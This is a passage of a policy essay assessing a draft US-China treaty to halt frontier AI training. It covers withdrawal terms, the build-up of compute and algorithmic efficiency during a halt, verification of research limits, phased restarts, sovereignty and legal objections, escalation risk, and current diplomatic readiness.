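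Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place indefinitely. That is a sensible default for a catastrophic risk, since one worried government can prevent a restart. But a government that is losing economically from the halt and sees no prospect of agreement can withdraw. The draft requires 12 months' notice and makes the departing country hand over its large clusters and chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. No one could force the United States or China to do this. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including installing switches that let each government permanently disable the other's clusters, or keeping important data centres in third countries.

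Three things can build up during a halt, the first of which is chips. If a million H100s were running permitted work when the halt began and their owner broke the agreement, the chips would take 29 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. If the permitted stock doubled every year, that time would fall to under four days after three years. The draft's limit on chip production addresses this, but manufacturers and companies that want more capacity for existing models would resist it.

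Algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues use the lowest of the rates given earlier, a factor of 3 each year, or 27 over three years. Combined with the growth in chips, this means a model that took 29 days to train at the start would take about three hours. Single discoveries can speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7. This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware, though its writers dislike doing so.

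Restrictions on research are much harder to verify than restrictions on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But a few people with ordinary computers could still make progress that no sensor would detect. The restrictions would also require governments to interfere with scientific freedom in a way that most democracies avoid.

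The incentive to defect grows as a secret run becomes cheaper and quicker. In the first example, if the gain from cheating, G, rises from 10 to 40 while L stays at 20, the required probability of detection rises from one third to two thirds, while smaller clusters make detection harder. Governments also change, and a new leader may not share the fear that led to the agreement. Verification therefore needs to become stronger the longer a halt lasts.

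The build-up also makes ending a halt dangerous. If all restrictions ended on the same day, developers could use years of accumulated chips and ideas at once. Governments could instead raise the threshold in small steps and have inspectors confirm each step before taking the next. After a short emergency halt, the two sides could take turns restarting equal shares of their chips, so that neither gained much by going first.

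### The case against, and the replies

Countries outside the Executive Council would give up a great deal of sovereignty. Under the draft, a French university that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about two weeks' work for 16 H100s, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Scher and colleagues reply that membership brings access to chips and AI services, and that military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. The concession on military and intelligence sites would mostly benefit large states. A small country might fairly object to accepting more intrusion than the two countries that created most of the risk.

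Some countries would refuse to join. The draft would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, though they could still rent monitored computing in member countries. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China together could persuade or pressure almost everyone. This seems plausible while the chip supply chain stays concentrated, and the exclusion would work for some years. But exclusion would also give these countries a strong reason to build their own chips, and they would have time to do so if the halt lasted decades.

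Non-members also have a legal objection. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, so countries outside the agreement would not be held to the promise not to retaliate against protective actions. Scher and colleagues base these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits striking first. Applying it to the training of a model would be a very broad reading.

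The two leading states could abuse their position by approving each other's projects and rejecting everyone else's, while claiming to act for safety. The draft forbids using protective actions for other purposes and has the council review each one, but the council works by consensus, so a member could block criticism of its own attack. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries a greater danger of tyranny, because whoever first builds a controllable superintelligence might answer to nobody. That argument supports some agreement but doesn't justify a council of two. Adding members with a vote on inspections and reviews would make abuse harder, but it would also slow decisions.

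Escalation is the hardest objection to answer, because a government might act on faulty intelligence and attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Scher and colleagues hope that clear conditions will deter violations, making attacks unnecessary. Clear conditions help both sides predict each other's actions, but a rule that authorises force on "credible evidence" lets each government judge its own evidence. Between nuclear powers, it would be wiser to focus on access, early warning and the ability to switch off suspect chips while inspectors look. Those measures could also stop some dangerous projects that a government would never dare to bomb.

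### Readiness

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue and create an incident channel, but they have not published a threshold for alerts or a procedure for answering them. No two governments have agreed to a joint halt on AI work, and the only complete treaty text is a proposal from a research institute.

Within months, the two governments could name the channel's staff, define the first kinds of alert and rehearse them. They could also agree in principle to switch off their largest known data centres in an emergency and admit each other's inspectors to confirm the shutdown. A permanent agreement with a trusted registry, a technical body and a workable way of handling violations would take years. It is doubtful that any arrangement could hold back research for decades.

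Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments adopted the nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, by contrast, opened without a particular crisis to prompt them. The American–Chinese channel followed the alarm over Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, but no emergency had called for a joint halt.
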